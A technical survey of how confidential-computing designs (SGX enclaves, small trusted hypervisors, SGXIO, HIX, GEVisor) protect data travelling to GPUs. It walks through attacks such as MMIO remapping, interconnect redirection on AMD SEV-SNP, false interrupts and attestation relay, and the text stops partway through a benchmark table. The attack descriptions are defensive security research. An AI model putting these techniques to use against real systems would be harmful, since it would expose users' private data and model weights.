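# Isolating accelerator input and output with enclaves and hypervisors in confidential computing

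## How a program reaches an accelerator and who can interfere

Confidential computing uses processor hardware to keep data secret and intact while a program works on it, even from the owner of the machine and the software that manages it. Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a program has to hold its data in readable form to compute, and on an ordinary computer the operating system can read the memory of every program it runs. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) prevent this for part of a program by letting it set up an enclave, a region of its memory that the CPU closes to everything outside, including the operating system. Some processors offer confidential virtual machines, in which the CPU protects the memory of a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the host computer. Intel's version is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP and Arm's is CCA. *SoK* (Schneider,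 Masti and colleagues, 2022) surveys these and other designs, which it calls trusted execution environments (TEEs).

Most AI computation runs on an accelerator, a processor beside the CPU, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). To reach it, data has to leave the enclave and pass through memory and a device driver that the operating system controls. A hypervisor can protect the data on this path because it runs below the operating system and controls which physical memory and devices the operating system can reach. *Building GPU TEEs using CPU Secure Enclaves with GEVisor* (Wu, Tian and Kim, 2023) describes GEVisor, a small hypervisor built for this purpose.

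Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, gets the result of all the money spent on training it and can run the model without the developer's permission or restrictions. Prompts can contain medical records, unpublished code or legal correspondence, and training data can contain the same things in bulk. An ordinary GPU needs the weights, prompts and training data in readable form. Someone who alters weights or commands on their way to the GPU can also change a model's answers, and the user may see no sign of it.

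### One matrix, there and back

Suppose an application uses a GPU to square a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 four-byte numbers. The matrix fills 16 MB, or 4,096 memory pages of 4 KB. Two pieces of software connect the application to the GPU. The GPU runtime, such as NVIDIA's CUDA, is a library the application uses to send data and commands. The device driver is operating-system software that sets up and manages the GPU.

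According to Wu and colleagues, the runtime first calls the function cuCtxCreate, which makes the driver create a GPU context, the application's separate address space on the GPU. The driver also gives the context a channel, the only route by which commands can enter the GPU, and writes page tables into the GPU's memory. These tables determine which parts of that memory the context can reach. A hostile operating system controls the driver, so it could create a second context, map the victim's GPU pages into it, and read the matrix after it reaches those pages.

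The driver then creates two buffers that the application can access. One is in main memory and carries data, which the GPU reads and writes by direct memory access (DMA), without involving the CPU. The other carries commands by memory-mapped I/O (MMIO), in which the CPU reads and writes memory addresses that map to the device's registers or memory. On Linux, an application obtains these shared regions through the mmap system call and passes other requests to the driver through ioctl (Kuvaiskii, Kumar and Vij, 2022, *Computation offloading to hardware accelerators in Intel® SGX and Gramine Library OS*).

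The application then calls cuMemcpyHtoD ("host to device"), and the runtime copies the matrix into the DMA buffer. This leaves a readable copy in memory that the operating system allocated. A hostile operating system can read this copy from any CPU core or change an entry before the GPU fetches it.

The GPU also needs an instruction to fetch the data. In the account by Wu and colleagues, the runtime writes commands into a buffer in the MMIO region. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) gives a more detailed sequence for NVIDIA hardware:

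1. The driver software writes the commands into a memory area called the pushbuffer.
2. It adds a 64-bit entry, with the address and length of those commands, to a queue.
3. It advances the queue's pointer and writes the channel's identifier to a "doorbell" register.
4. The GPU fetches the queue entry, works out the address, and fetches the commands itself.

The Linux kernel documentation's *User Mode Queues* describes a similar arrangement for AMD's GPUs, with a ring buffer for the queue and a doorbell in the device's MMIO range. When the pushbuffer is in main memory, a design that protects only the MMIO range covers the doorbell but not the commands.

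A hostile operating system can write its own commands at this point. It can also redirect the application's commands, as Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*. Privileged software can remap the MMIO region, or rewrite the device registers that record which addresses belong to which device, so that the PCI Express bus delivers the traffic somewhere else.

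Once the GPU has its commands, its copy engine reads the 16 MB across the bus and its compute engine squares the matrix. Jang and colleagues note that the operating system can also redirect DMA by substituting other memory pages for the intended buffer. To retrieve the result, the application calls cuMemcpyDtoH ("device to host"), the GPU writes the product into the DMA buffer, and the runtime copies it back. The operating system can read the product, falsify it, or replace it with an older genuine result. Kuvaiskii and colleagues warn that the operating system can also change the data after the application has checked it and before the application uses it.

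After the last copy, the driver frees the context and the buffers, and whoever receives those pages next may find the matrix still in them. Jang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which carelessly freed GPU memory leaked data, so protecting the path includes erasing both memories.

Most of the kernel driver's work in this sequence is setup. NVIDIA's documentation describes the doorbell register as accessible to drivers that run in user mode, outside the operating system's kernel, so an application can submit work without calling the kernel each time. This makes it plausible to leave the kernel driver in place without trusting it, but another component would have to check the driver's mappings and then block its access to the buffers.

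### Where the enclave's protection ends

Moving the application into an SGX enclave protects the matrix before the first copy and after the last one, but not in between.

SGX protects enclave memory in three ways. It keeps enclave pages in a reserved part of main memory, with a hidden record of which enclave owns each page and at which address. The CPU checks each address translation against that record, so the operating system cannot substitute a page undetected. The CPU also encrypts enclave data before it leaves the processor's cache, according to the Linux kernel documentation on SGX. Costan and Devadas write in *Intel SGX Explained* that the CPU's memory controllers reject any DMA request aimed at the reserved memory.

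That last rule blocks the GPU as well as malicious devices. Because the GPU cannot read from protected memory, the enclave must first copy a matrix into ordinary memory, where none of the three defences applies.

Kuvaiskii and colleagues at Intel Labs extended Gramine, a system for running unmodified Linux programs in enclaves, to let these programs use devices. A sample video-conversion program reached 95% of its original speed inside an enclave. Protecting the traffic between the enclave and the device is explicitly not one of their goals, and they leave it to the application. Their result is good evidence that an enclave can communicate with an accelerator without losing much speed, but it doesn't show that this communication can be private.

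An application could encrypt the matrix before copying it to the GPU, which would then need a key and a program to decrypt it. Wu and colleagues argue that this is circular, because the program would have to reach the GPU safely before the safe channel exists. They also object to the overhead of encrypting everything. They instead leave the data readable and control who can reach the memory that holds it, which depends on how the computer translates addresses.

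### Two translations and a trap

Programs use virtual addresses. The operating system keeps a page table for each process, which translates virtual addresses into physical ones page by page and records whether the process may read or write each page. On a machine with a hypervisor, this translation gives only a guest-physical address, which is a location in what the operating system treats as physical memory. The CPU then uses a second table, controlled by the hypervisor, to translate that address into a host-physical address, the real location. Intel calls the second table the extended page table (EPT), and AMD and Arm have equivalents.

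Suppose one number in the DMA buffer has the virtual address 0x00401A38. The last three hexadecimal digits, A38, are its position within a 4 KB page. Address translation changes only the page number in front of them.

| Kind of address | Value | Table that translates it | Who controls the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual | 0x00401A38 | Page table of the process | Operating system |
| Guest-physical | 0x12345A38 | Extended page table | Hypervisor |
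| Host-physical | 0x2B7C1A38 | None; the CPU accesses memory here | |

The EPT is a tree of tables with 512 entries each. Intel's processor manual describes how the CPU splits a 48-bit guest-physical address into four nine-bit indices and a twelve-bit position within the page. For the address 0x12345A38, the indices are 0, 0, 145 and 325. The CPU follows entry 0 of the top table to a second table, entry 0 of the second to a third, and entry 145 of the third to a fourth. Entry 325 of the fourth table contains the host page number, 0x2B7C1. Bit 0 of that entry permits reading and bit 1 permits writing.

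The hypervisor now clears both bits. It cannot clear the read bit alone, because Intel's processors reject an entry that allows writing without reading. It must also discard the old translations cached by the CPU, or the CPU could keep using the withdrawn permission.

A hostile operating system then tries to read the number. The first check succeeds because the operating system's own page table grants permission. The CPU next walks the EPT and reaches entry 325, which does not grant read permission. This causes an EPT violation. The CPU blocks the read, suspends the operating system and transfers control to the hypervisor, which is called a VM exit. The hypervisor can look up the page's owner in a memory-region table, a protected list of which enclave owns which device-related memory range, and allow or refuse the access.

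The operating system cannot gain access by editing its own page table. If it points a different virtual address at guest page 0x12345, the CPU still uses the same EPT entry, 325. The operating system also cannot restore the missing bits in that entry, as long as the hypervisor denies it access to the pages that hold the EPT. The same method works for MMIO, because the CPU translates the addresses of device registers in the same way.

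DMA bypasses the EPT because the CPU checks the EPT only when an instruction accesses memory. The operating system, though blocked from host page 0x2B7C1, could therefore program a network card to read that page and send the contents away. The IOMMU (Arm's version is the SMMU) can stop the card because it translates and restricts the addresses that devices use for DMA. According to Intel's April 2026 specification, each request carries a 16-bit number that identifies the device, and the IOMMU uses this number to select the device's translation tables. In the specification's example, two devices both request address 4000h, and the IOMMU directs one to 6000h and the other to 3000h. The hypervisor protects the matrix by mapping its pages in the GPU's tables but not in the network card's.

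Even with correct tables, an IOMMU does not stop the operating system from reading a protected page with an ordinary CPU instruction. The IOMMU restricts only devices, so a hypervisor also needs EPT to restrict the CPU. The hypervisor must also keep control of the IOMMU's tables, because a hostile operating system could otherwise rewrite them.

After an EPT violation, a hypervisor can examine the access and let the CPU retry it. According to Intel's specification, a device generally cannot restart a failed DMA request, so the hypervisor has to fill in the IOMMU's tables correctly beforehand. Neither the CPU's MMU nor the IOMMU checks what the GPU does inside its own memory. There, separation between contexts depends on the GPU's page tables, which the driver writes.

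### What the user has to trust

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw anywhere in it can defeat that protection, so designers try to keep it small. The main argument against moving the GPU driver into the TCB is that drivers are very large.

Besides the hypervisor, Wu and colleagues' own approach requires trusting the CPU, the GPU and its memory, the firmware of both the GPU and the computer, and the mechanism that measures the hypervisor at launch. They exclude physical attacks, denial of service, and side channels, which are leaks through indirect traces such as timing. Excluding physical attacks matters because their approach leaves the matrix unencrypted outside the enclave. Someone with probes on the memory or the PCI Express bus could read it, and in a cloud the provider has physical possession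 of the machine.

A remote user cannot inspect any of this directly and relies on attestation, a signed report of which hardware and software is running. In the usual procedure, as Schneider and colleagues describe it, each component computes a cryptographic hash of the next one before handing over control. This hash, or measurement, identifies the next component's initial contents. The measurements are signed with a protected key, and the user compares them with the expected values.

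This chain of measurements starts at the root of trust, which Schneider and colleagues classify as static, dynamic or hardware-based. With a static root of trust, the chain starts with the first code that runs after a reset, and the TCB includes all the startup software that runs before the enclave. With a dynamic root of trust, a special CPU instruction suspends other software, disables devices and interrupts, and measures a fresh module, so earlier startup code need not be trustworthy. GEVisor uses a dynamic root of trust, but its designers still have to trust the computer's firmware, part of which, system management mode, can interrupt a running hypervisor.

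Attestation identifies software but does not establish its quality. A hypervisor with a serious bug still has a valid measurement, so the size of the TCB and formal proofs about it matter separately.

Designs in this field follow one of two trust models, which give the hypervisor opposite roles. In the measured-hypervisor model, the user runs an enclave and trusts a small hypervisor after checking its measurement. The adversary is the operating system, including its driver. Wu and colleagues also count the cloud provider's general-purpose hypervisor, a separate program from the small one, as an adversary. The small hypervisor must run in the CPU's most privileged virtualization mode, so the provider has to agree to install it. Wu and colleagues therefore assume that the provider cooperates, though the user does not otherwise trust the provider.

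Costan and Devadas write that SGX's threat model assumes all privileged software, including hypervisors, may be malicious. Combining SGX with a small trusted hypervisor therefore gives uneven protection. If an attacker took over the hypervisor, SGX would still protect the pages inside the enclave, but the attacker could read the matrix in the DMA buffer.

In the confidential virtual machine model, the host's hypervisor is the adversary. The user trusts the guest operating system and its GPU driver, which run inside the protected machine. The host still allocates memory and assigns devices, but the permissions it sets cannot protect the guest from the host, so the CPU has to enforce the boundary. The host also decides which GPU the virtual machine gets and carries the traffic between them. The virtual machine therefore needs proof that it is talking to a genuine GPU, and a channel that the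 host can neither read nor alter. A memory-region table in the host's hypervisor can provide neither, so commercial GPUs such as NVIDIA's H100 have built-in protection.

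## Design analysis: what a hypervisor must control to isolate a device

EPT and the IOMMU control access to an address, but not which device responds there. Zhou, Gligor and colleagues (2012) analysed this gap in *Building Verifiable Trusted Path on Commodity x86 Computers* and designed a hypervisor to close it. A trusted path is a protected channel between a user's input or output device and a program the user trusts. They assumed that the operating system is compromised but still manages all the other devices in the machine. They found that isolating address spaces is not enough, because devices on a PC share configuration state. Software assigns each device its address ranges and interrupt numbers, so hostile software can give one device a range or number that belongs to another.

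I/O ports are the simplest case. Besides memory, x86 processors have 65,536 numbered ports, which software reads and writes with special instructions. Intel's processors let a hypervisor mark ports in an 8 KB bitmap with one bit per port, and any attempt to use a marked port causes a VM exit. The hypervisor can thus block the operating system from using a protected device's ports. But many devices have adjustable port numbers, so the operating system could move a second device onto the same ports, where it might receive the program's output or respond in place of the protected device. The hypervisor therefore has to check port assignments as well as port accesses.

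### The MMIO mapping attack

The same technique works on memory-mapped I/O. Each PCI device has base address registers, which hold the starting addresses of the ranges it responds to, and software can rewrite these registers.

Suppose a machine has only 256 bytes of physical address space, and its hypervisor can set permissions for blocks of 16 bytes. The GPU's registers are at 0x80 to 0x8F and a network card's are at 0xA0 to 0xAF. The hypervisor uses EPT to give the protected program the GPU's range and the operating system the network card's range. The operating system can then steal a command in four steps:

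| Step | Action | EPT check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operating system writes 0x80 into the network card's base address register | Does not cover this register | Card and GPU both claim 0x80 to 0x8F |
| 2 | Program writes a GPU command to 0x84 | Passes, because the program owns this range | Card stores the command |
| 3 | Operating system writes 0xA0 back into the card's register | Does not cover this register | Card returns to its old range |
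| 4 | Operating system reads 0xA4 | Passes, because the operating system owns this range | Card returns the program's command |

In step 2, the bus layout determines which of the two devices answers. An attacker can make the outcome certain by swapping the devices' address ranges, as Jang and colleagues illustrate in their slides on HIX, their design for isolating GPUs. With the GPU at 0xA0, the operating system can also send it commands directly.

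EPT worked correctly, since nobody used an address without permission. The IOMMU was not involved because it checks DMA, and these were all CPU accesses. Stricter permissions would not help, because the program must be able to write to its GPU and the operating system must be able to use its network card.

The hypervisor must control changes to the base address registers of every device, including devices the program never uses, and to the address ranges of the bridges that connect them. It can't refuse all changes, because an operating system finds out how much address space a device needs by writing all ones to the register and reading back the result. HIX freezes the routing in hardware, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this blocks the query. GEVisor also checks device addresses, but in software.

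A closely related attack still works on recent servers. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) demonstrated it against AMD's SEV-SNP, where the host's hypervisor is the adversary. AMD's processors contain a security processor that enforces the protection and performs some memory operations at the hypervisor's request. The malicious hypervisor moved the address range of an on-chip component to overlap ordinary memory, then asked the security processor to write to that memory. The address passed the security processor's check, but the chip's internal network delivered the data to the component.

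The researchers used these writes to turn off the IOMMU's protection of confidential virtual machines. They could then forge attestation reports and switch on debugging in a victim's virtual machine. The attacks took between 1 and 25 milliseconds and succeeded every time, on two generations of AMD processors. AMD acknowledged the findings and issued two vulnerability numbers.

### Guarding configuration space

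Base address registers are part of PCI configuration space, a block of registers that every device has. Software can access this space in two ways. The older way is to write the register's number to I/O port 0xCF8 and then transfer the data through I/O port 0xCFC. PCI Express adds a memory-mapped window with 4 KB for each device function, or 256 MB for the maximum of 65,536 functions.

Guarding this window looks circular. The hypervisor must guard configuration space to prevent MMIO mapping attacks, but the window is itself reached by MMIO, so the hypervisor can guard it only if nobody can remap MMIO. If the operating system could move the window to a new address, it could rewrite any base address register from there without causing a VM exit.

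Zhou and colleagues avoid this circular dependency by starting with the chipset, whose settings determine where the window is. The two port numbers are fixed in hardware, so the hypervisor can intercept them before it has secured anything else. On Intel machines, the window's starting address is in a chipset register that software can reach through those ports. The hypervisor can refuse changes to that register and then withdraw the operating system's EPT permissions for the window. After that, any attempt by the operating system to change configuration space, through the ports or the window, causes a VM exit, and the hypervisor can inspect the change before making it.

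Configuration space can also give access to registers outside it. Giersfeld and colleagues describe two registers in the PCI configuration space of AMD's processors that work as a pair: software writes an address to one and transfers data through the other. The pair gives access to a separate 4 GB address space containing control registers for every component on the chip, including the memory controllers and the IOMMU. Linux uses it for routine jobs such as reading temperatures. It also contains the base addresses that the BREAKFAST attack changed. A hypervisor that looked only for changes to ordinary base address registers would miss changes to these addresses.

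### False interrupts and shared identifiers

An interrupt is a signal that makes the CPU stop and run a handler, for instance when a GPU has finished a transfer. Modern PCI devices send interrupts by writing a number to a reserved range of memory addresses. A device under the operating system's control can forge the protected device's interrupt by making the same write, and software on one CPU core can send a false interrupt to another. A driver that acts on a false "finished" signal might read the result buffer too early and return an old or incomplete matrix.

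Interrupt remapping, a function of the IOMMU, counters false device interrupts by looking up each interrupt in a table, where it can reject one from the wrong sender. The hypervisor must control that table and also intercept false interrupts from other CPU cores. A driver can also avoid interrupts by repeatedly reading a status register, as in Jang and colleagues' prototype.

A false interrupt can expose a virtual machine's memory as well as upset its timing. *WeSee* (2024) describes an attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor falsely triggers a handler inside the protected virtual machine. The handler normally helps with operations that need the hypervisor, such as writes to a device. For such a write, it copies a value from the virtual machine into unencrypted memory that the hypervisor can read. The attackers triggered the handler when no write had taken place and controlled the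 pointer it followed, so they could choose which of the victim's memory it copied.

DMA has a similar identity problem, because some devices share the identifier that selects their IOMMU tables. Red Hat's *A Deep-dive into IOMMU Groups* explains that on a typical PC, all conventional PCI devices (the generation before PCI Express) share the identifier of the bridge that connects them. If a protected device and a hostile one are behind the same bridge, the IOMMU cannot distinguish them, so the hostile device can also reach the protected buffer.

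Linux treats such devices as a group. The Linux kernel documentation's *VFIO* defines a group as a set of devices that the system can isolate from all others, and it makes the group the unit of ownership. A hypervisor can follow the same rule and refuse to protect one member of a group while the operating system controls another. This matters less for current GPUs, which are PCI Express devices with their own identifiers.

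### Direct transfers between devices

PCI Express switches create a more serious problem for AI systems. In a peer-to-peer transfer, one device reads from or writes to another directly. GPUs use these transfers to exchange data with each other, and network cards use them to deliver data to GPU memory without going through main memory. A switch can forward the request between two devices below it, so the request never reaches the IOMMU, which is on the CPU's side of the switch. A hostile network card could therefore read a GPU's memory even if the hypervisor had set up the IOMMU's tables correctly.

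A PCI Express feature called Access Control Services (ACS) can make a switch send these requests up to the CPU's root complex, the top of the PCI Express tree, where the IOMMU can check them. *GPU troubleshooting*, part of NVIDIA's guide to its library for communication between GPUs, warns that this detour can significantly reduce performance. An AI developer who trains a model on many GPUs therefore has a strong reason to turn ACS off.

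As a compromise, a device can ask the IOMMU for an address translation in advance, keep it, and mark later requests as already translated. For virtual machines with GPUs, NVIDIA recommends ACS settings that let requests with this mark take the direct route. But *IOTLB-SC* (2022) points out that a malicious device can put the mark on any request and so bypass the IOMMU's translation and isolation. The compromise is therefore safe only if every device allowed to use the mark is trustworthy. This trust may be reasonable for a GPU already in the TCB, but it is harder to justify for a network card that the operating system controls.

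NVIDIA instructs administrators to apply these settings on the host after every restart, because the machine does not retain them. A small trusted hypervisor would have to apply them itself and prevent the operating system from changing them. Jang and colleagues avoid the problem by not supporting peer-to-peer transfers, which also rules out a technique that large training systems use for speed.

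### Drivers inside the protected program

These controls keep other software and devices away from the protected device, but the device still needs a driver. Zhou and colleagues put the driver inside the protected program. The hypervisor then has to manage ports, address ranges, interrupts and DMA, but needs no code specific to a particular keyboard or display. A program has to trust only the drivers it includes, and a bug in one program's driver does not put every other program at risk. If the drivers were in the hypervisor, each new driver would add to the code that all programs have to trust.

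Their case study was a trusted path to a keyboard and a screen. The system's whole TCB has about 16,000 lines of code, which is small enough for a careful person to review and shows that the controls in their analysis do not require a large hypervisor.

Little in that case study applies to GPUs. A keyboard produces a few bytes for each keystroke, and a text screen of 80 by 25 characters takes about 4,000 bytes. Both need only simple drivers, and speed hardly matters. A GPU has to receive many megabytes quickly, keep several users' contexts apart in its own memory, and run programs. GPU drivers are therefore large. Wu and colleagues count 1.79 million lines in AMD's GPU driver in Linux 5.9 and 209,000 in nouveau, an open-source driver for NVIDIA's GPUs. AMD's driver is about 112 times the size of Zhou and colleagues' entire TCB, and nouveau is about 13 times the size.

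Wu and colleagues add that moving a driver out of the kernel may be impossible when its source code is secret, as it is for most commercial GPUs. NVIDIA now has an open-source kernel driver, which weakens this objection but not the one about size. GEVisor leaves the driver in the operating system and is designed to remove the need to trust it.

### SGXIO

Weiser and Werner (2017), in *SGXIO*, object to another part of the 2012 design. That design separates trusted and untrusted software completely, so the hypervisor has to do much of an operating system's work for the protected programs, including allocating their memory and scheduling, launching and attesting to them. SGX already has launch and attestation functions, and it lets an untrusted operating system manage an enclave's memory and schedule its execution without seeing its contents. Weiser and Werner therefore combine SGX with a trusted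 hypervisor that handles only the path to the device.

In SGXIO, the user's application runs in an enclave on an ordinary operating system, and the hypervisor confines that operating system to a virtual machine. The drivers for protected devices run outside the virtual machine, directly on the hypervisor. Each driver has exclusive access to its device, and the hypervisor isolates the drivers from one another. The sensitive part of each driver also runs in an enclave, so that SGX can identify it and help it share a key with the application.

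Data from a keyboard, for example, goes to the driver over a connection that the hypervisor protects. The driver encrypts the data and passes it through the operating system to the application's enclave, which decrypts it. The driver looks like two virtual devices to the operating system. One behaves like a normal keyboard for everyday use, and the other carries the encrypted data.

In SGXIO, the application and the driver agree on a key by using SGX's local attestation in an unusual way. Normally, one enclave requests a report from the CPU and sends it to another enclave on the same machine. The report includes a 128-bit authentication code, which the receiving enclave can check by recalculating it. In SGXIO, the application's enclave requests a report containing a random number but does not send the report. It uses the authentication code as the key and sends the driver only the random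 number and its own identity. The driver's enclave can calculate the same code from these, but the operating system cannot.

### Joining the two attestations

SGX can attest to enclaves but not to a hypervisor, so SGXIO uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip, to attest to the hypervisor. The TPM records the startup measurements from the firmware to the hypervisor, which gives SGXIO a static root of trust.

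Weiser and Werner connect the two systems with a "trusted boot" enclave. It sends the TPM a fresh random number and receives a signed statement of the measurements. If the measurements match the expected hypervisor, the enclave approves the drivers, which can pass this result to applications. A remote user can then check the application by SGX attestation and rely on this chain of checks for the drivers and hypervisor.

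Weiser and Werner describe two attacks on the connection. In one, the cuckoo attack, the machine runs a corrupted hypervisor, and the attacker forwards the enclave's request to a TPM in another computer, which returns the expected measurements. The defence is to give the enclave the identity of the right TPM when the machine is first set up. The enclave stores this identity encrypted with a key that only the same CPU can reproduce.

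The other attack leaves the real hypervisor intact. The attacker runs a second copy of the driver's enclave inside the untrusted operating system and forwards the genuine approval to it. Both copies contain the same code, so SGX gives them the same measurement and keys, and the application cannot distinguish them. The attacker can then read what the application sends to the screen and supply false keystrokes, though the user's real keystrokes still go to the genuine driver. To prevent this, the hypervisor hides the TPM and the trusted boot enclave from the operating system, so a copy running there cannot obtain approval.

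Both attacks work without breaking SGX or the TPM, because neither mechanism can verify where the software at the other end is running. Any design that combines two roots of trust has to address this problem, including one that links a CPU's attestation to a GPU's.

### Would SGXIO work for a GPU?

Jang and colleagues object that SGXIO relies on device virtualization, which they say is too slow for GPUs. They cite two studies in which fully virtualized GPUs were much slower than GPUs used directly. But neither study measured SGXIO, and Weiser and Werner give no measurements of a working system, so the objection is an inference from other designs.

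The inference is plausible but not certain. In SGXIO, the driver has exclusive use of the physical device, and the virtual device sits only between the driver and the operating system. The hypervisor therefore does not have to imitate a GPU's internal behaviour for each command, a task that can make full virtualization slow. The application would still have to encrypt the 16 MB matrix and send it through the operating system to the driver, which would decrypt it for the GPU. Weiser and Werner concede that devices with high data rates might need the operating system's cooperation. Their design also puts the GPU driver back into the TCB, with all the code that Wu and colleagues counted.

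SGXIO's assumptions suit a personal computer better than a cloud. It is meant to protect someone typing a bank password on a laptop, who, unlike a cloud customer, has physical control of the machine. Weiser and Werner therefore exclude physical attacks. They also exclude side channels.

### The limits of a list

The 2012 analysis is convincing about what a hypervisor must control because, for each item on its list, it gives an attack that works if the hypervisor leaves that item out. The MMIO mapping attack, for example, defeats any design that protects addresses but lets the operating system move devices. This evidence does not depend on a particular prototype, and it applies to a GPU as well as to a keyboard.

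A design analysis cannot establish that its list of what a hypervisor must control is complete. The 2012 list omits the false "already translated" mark. *IOTLB-SC* mentions two other ways around an IOMMU. A malicious device can add entries to the IOMMU's tables before the firmware activates the IOMMU, and sharing a small buffer with a device can expose the rest of the buffer's memory page. With 4 KB pages, sharing a 100-byte buffer also exposes the other 3,996 bytes.

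New hardware adds to the list of things a hypervisor must control. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) broke SEV-SNP by redirecting traffic on AMD's internal network, which made the security processor set up the protection incorrectly without detecting the failure. Giersfeld and colleagues suggest locking the base addresses of on-chip components before any untrusted code runs, but they warn that public lists of those components may be incomplete, so a designer could miss registers that need locking. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, which covers both attacks, describes the network's configuration as too complex to test exhaustively or to verify formally at scale.

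Even if the list were complete, the hypervisor's code might not implement it correctly. Weiser and Werner assume that all the code in their TCB is correct. To make that assumption more credible for the hypervisor, they recommend seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines with a formal proof of correctness. However, seL4's developers first proved it correct for Arm processors, and SGXIO needs Intel processors. The proof also doesn't cover the drivers, which would be by far the largest part of the trusted code if the device were a GPU.

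## Emulated prototypes: region tables built into the processor

HIX, a 2019 design by Jang and colleagues, uses the processor instead of a hypervisor to record who may use a GPU. Like SGX, it does not trust hypervisors. It needs changes to the CPU and the PCI Express root complex, but works with an unmodified GPU. No such CPU existed, so the researchers emulated one and connected it to a real GPU.

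### The GPU enclave

HIX moves the essential parts of the GPU driver out of the operating system and into an enclave, which Jang and colleagues call the GPU enclave. Only this enclave can control the GPU. Applications run in their own enclaves and send requests to the GPU enclave. The rest of the driver stays in the operating system and handles harmless tasks, such as assigning virtual addresses.

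SGX has no way to give an enclave a device, so HIX adds two instructions, EGCREATE and EGADD. Setup takes four steps:

1. The GPU enclave's process runs EGCREATE with the GPU's bus, device and function numbers. The CPU confirms that this is a real hardware GPU and that no other enclave owns it. It then records the GPU's number and the enclave's identifier in the GPU enclave control structure (GECS).
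2. EGCREATE also makes the root complex freeze the settings that route addresses to the GPU.
3. The enclave runs EGADD to register the GPU's MMIO ranges. For each one it gives a virtual address and a physical address. The CPU checks that these belong to the enclave and its GPU, and stores the pair in the trusted GPU MMIO region (TGMR) table.
4. The enclave measures the GPU's startup firmware to check that it is genuine, then resets the GPU to remove any program an attacker left there.

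The CPU keeps GECS and TGMR in SGX's reserved memory, where no software can read or change them.

### Four checks before a translation is cached

The operating system still writes the page tables, so HIX has to check what they contain. The CPU keeps recent address translations in a cache called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When it needs a translation that is not there, it reads one from the page table. For the GPU's MMIO range, HIX's hardware makes four comparisons before it adds the translation to the TLB:

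1. The running process is the GPU enclave recorded in GECS.
2. The virtual address in the translation is the one the enclave requested.
3. The virtual address matches the one in TGMR.
4. The physical address matches the one in TGMR.

Suppose TGMR pairs virtual address 0x7FFF2000 with physical address 0x8E001000, where the GPU's command buffer is. A hostile operating system edits the page table so that the virtual address leads to 0x12345000, a page of main memory that it can read. Without HIX, the enclave would write its next command there, but with HIX the CPU denies the access because the physical address does not match the one in TGMR. If the operating system instead maps 0x8E001000 into its own address space and tries to access it, the CPU denies the access because the running process is not the GPU enclave.

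The redirection in this example would also be a problem for a hypervisor that relied on EPT permissions alone. EPT can stop the operating system from reading a protected page, but it does not determine which virtual address maps to that page. The hypervisor would need another way to check that the enclave's virtual addresses still map to the right pages.

### MMIO lockdown

Correct translations don't help if another device responds at the GPU's address, as in the MMIO mapping attack. HIX prevents this with what Jang and colleagues call MMIO lockdown. After EGCREATE runs, the root complex inspects every write to PCI configuration space and discards any that would change the MMIO address map or the routing. The GPU enclave's measurement includes the routing registers, so a user can detect whether an attacker changed the routing before the lockdown.

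The lockdown's scope is unclear from its description. In one sentence, the processor must freeze the registers of all devices between the root complex and the GPU. In another, the root complex rejects every write that changes the address map. Only the second rule, which is broader, clearly stops an attacker from remapping a network card to the GPU's addresses, because the card might not be on the path to the GPU.

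The lockdown also blocks operating systems' address-size queries, which start with a write of all ones. Jang and colleagues suggest making an exception for these writes. The root complex would also have to allow the later write that restores the original address.

### Encrypted DMA

HIX controls access to the GPU's MMIO range but encrypts data that travels by DMA. Its four checks do not cover the DMA buffer, which is in ordinary memory, so HIX is designed for an attacker who can read and change everything there. The encryption is authenticated, so it hides the data and reveals any change to it, and a message counter prevents replay of old data.

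The application's enclave, the GPU enclave and the GPU agree on a key by Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method of deriving a shared secret over an open channel. To send a matrix, the application's enclave encrypts it into shared memory. The GPU enclave then has the GPU copy the encrypted matrix into its own memory and starts a program there that decrypts it. Results return by the reverse route. Because all three hold the same key, the GPU enclave does not have to decrypt and re-encrypt the matrix. HIX also splits large transfers into chunks and encrypts one chunk while the previous one is being transferred.

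Wu and colleagues' objection that encryption is circular seems weak against HIX, because the GPU enclave already has a protected MMIO route into the GPU's memory and can use it to deliver the decryption program. Their objection to the overhead is much stronger, and HIX's own measurements support it.

### If the operating system kills the GPU enclave

The operating system can request that the GPU enclave shut down. The enclave then stops the GPU's work, clears its data, returns the GPU to the operating system and notifies the applications.

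If the operating system forcibly kills the enclave, GECS and TGMR still list the dead enclave as the GPU's owner. No software can use the GPU, not even a new GPU enclave, until someone shuts the machine down and starts it again. This cold start clears the GPU's memory and both records.

This keeps the data secret but reduces availability. A hostile operating system can disable the GPU by killing one process, and a driver crash would presumably do the same. HIX does not try to prevent denial of service, but a cloud provider with many customers on one machine might find these restarts hard to accept.

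### Tests with a real GPU

Jang and colleagues built their prototype with KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, and QEMU, a program that emulates a computer's devices. Each new instruction caused a VM exit, and KVM then carried out the instruction. QEMU's emulated root port enforced the lockdown. KVM made the four translation checks when it handled EPT violations. The prototype therefore emulated the new processor with a hypervisor that enforced a region table through EPT. GEVisor later did something similar with its MRtable on unmodified hardware.

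The GPU was an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 580 with 1.5 GB of memory. Jang and colleagues used this old model because, according to their slides, Gdev, the open-source GPU software they adapted, did not support newer ones. The team compared HIX with unmodified Gdev, which has no protection.

The simplest tests of HIX added and multiplied matrices. With the largest matrices, 11,264 by 11,264, both operations moved 1,452 MB between the CPU and the GPU. Addition took 2,081 milliseconds without HIX and 4,881 with it, or 2.3 times as long. Multiplication went from 44,919 milliseconds to 47,770, an increase of 6%. The delays were nearly the same, at 2,800 milliseconds for addition and 2,851 for multiplication. With matrices of 8,192 by 8,192, which moved 768 MB, the delays were 1,440 and 1,442 milliseconds. HIX therefore added about 1.9 milliseconds per megabyte on this machine, regardless of how much work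 the GPU did with the data.

The researchers also ran nine programs from Rodinia, a standard set of GPU benchmarks:

| Program | Data moved (MB) | Gdev (ms) | HIX (ms) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathfinder | 256.0 | 246 | 626 | +154% |
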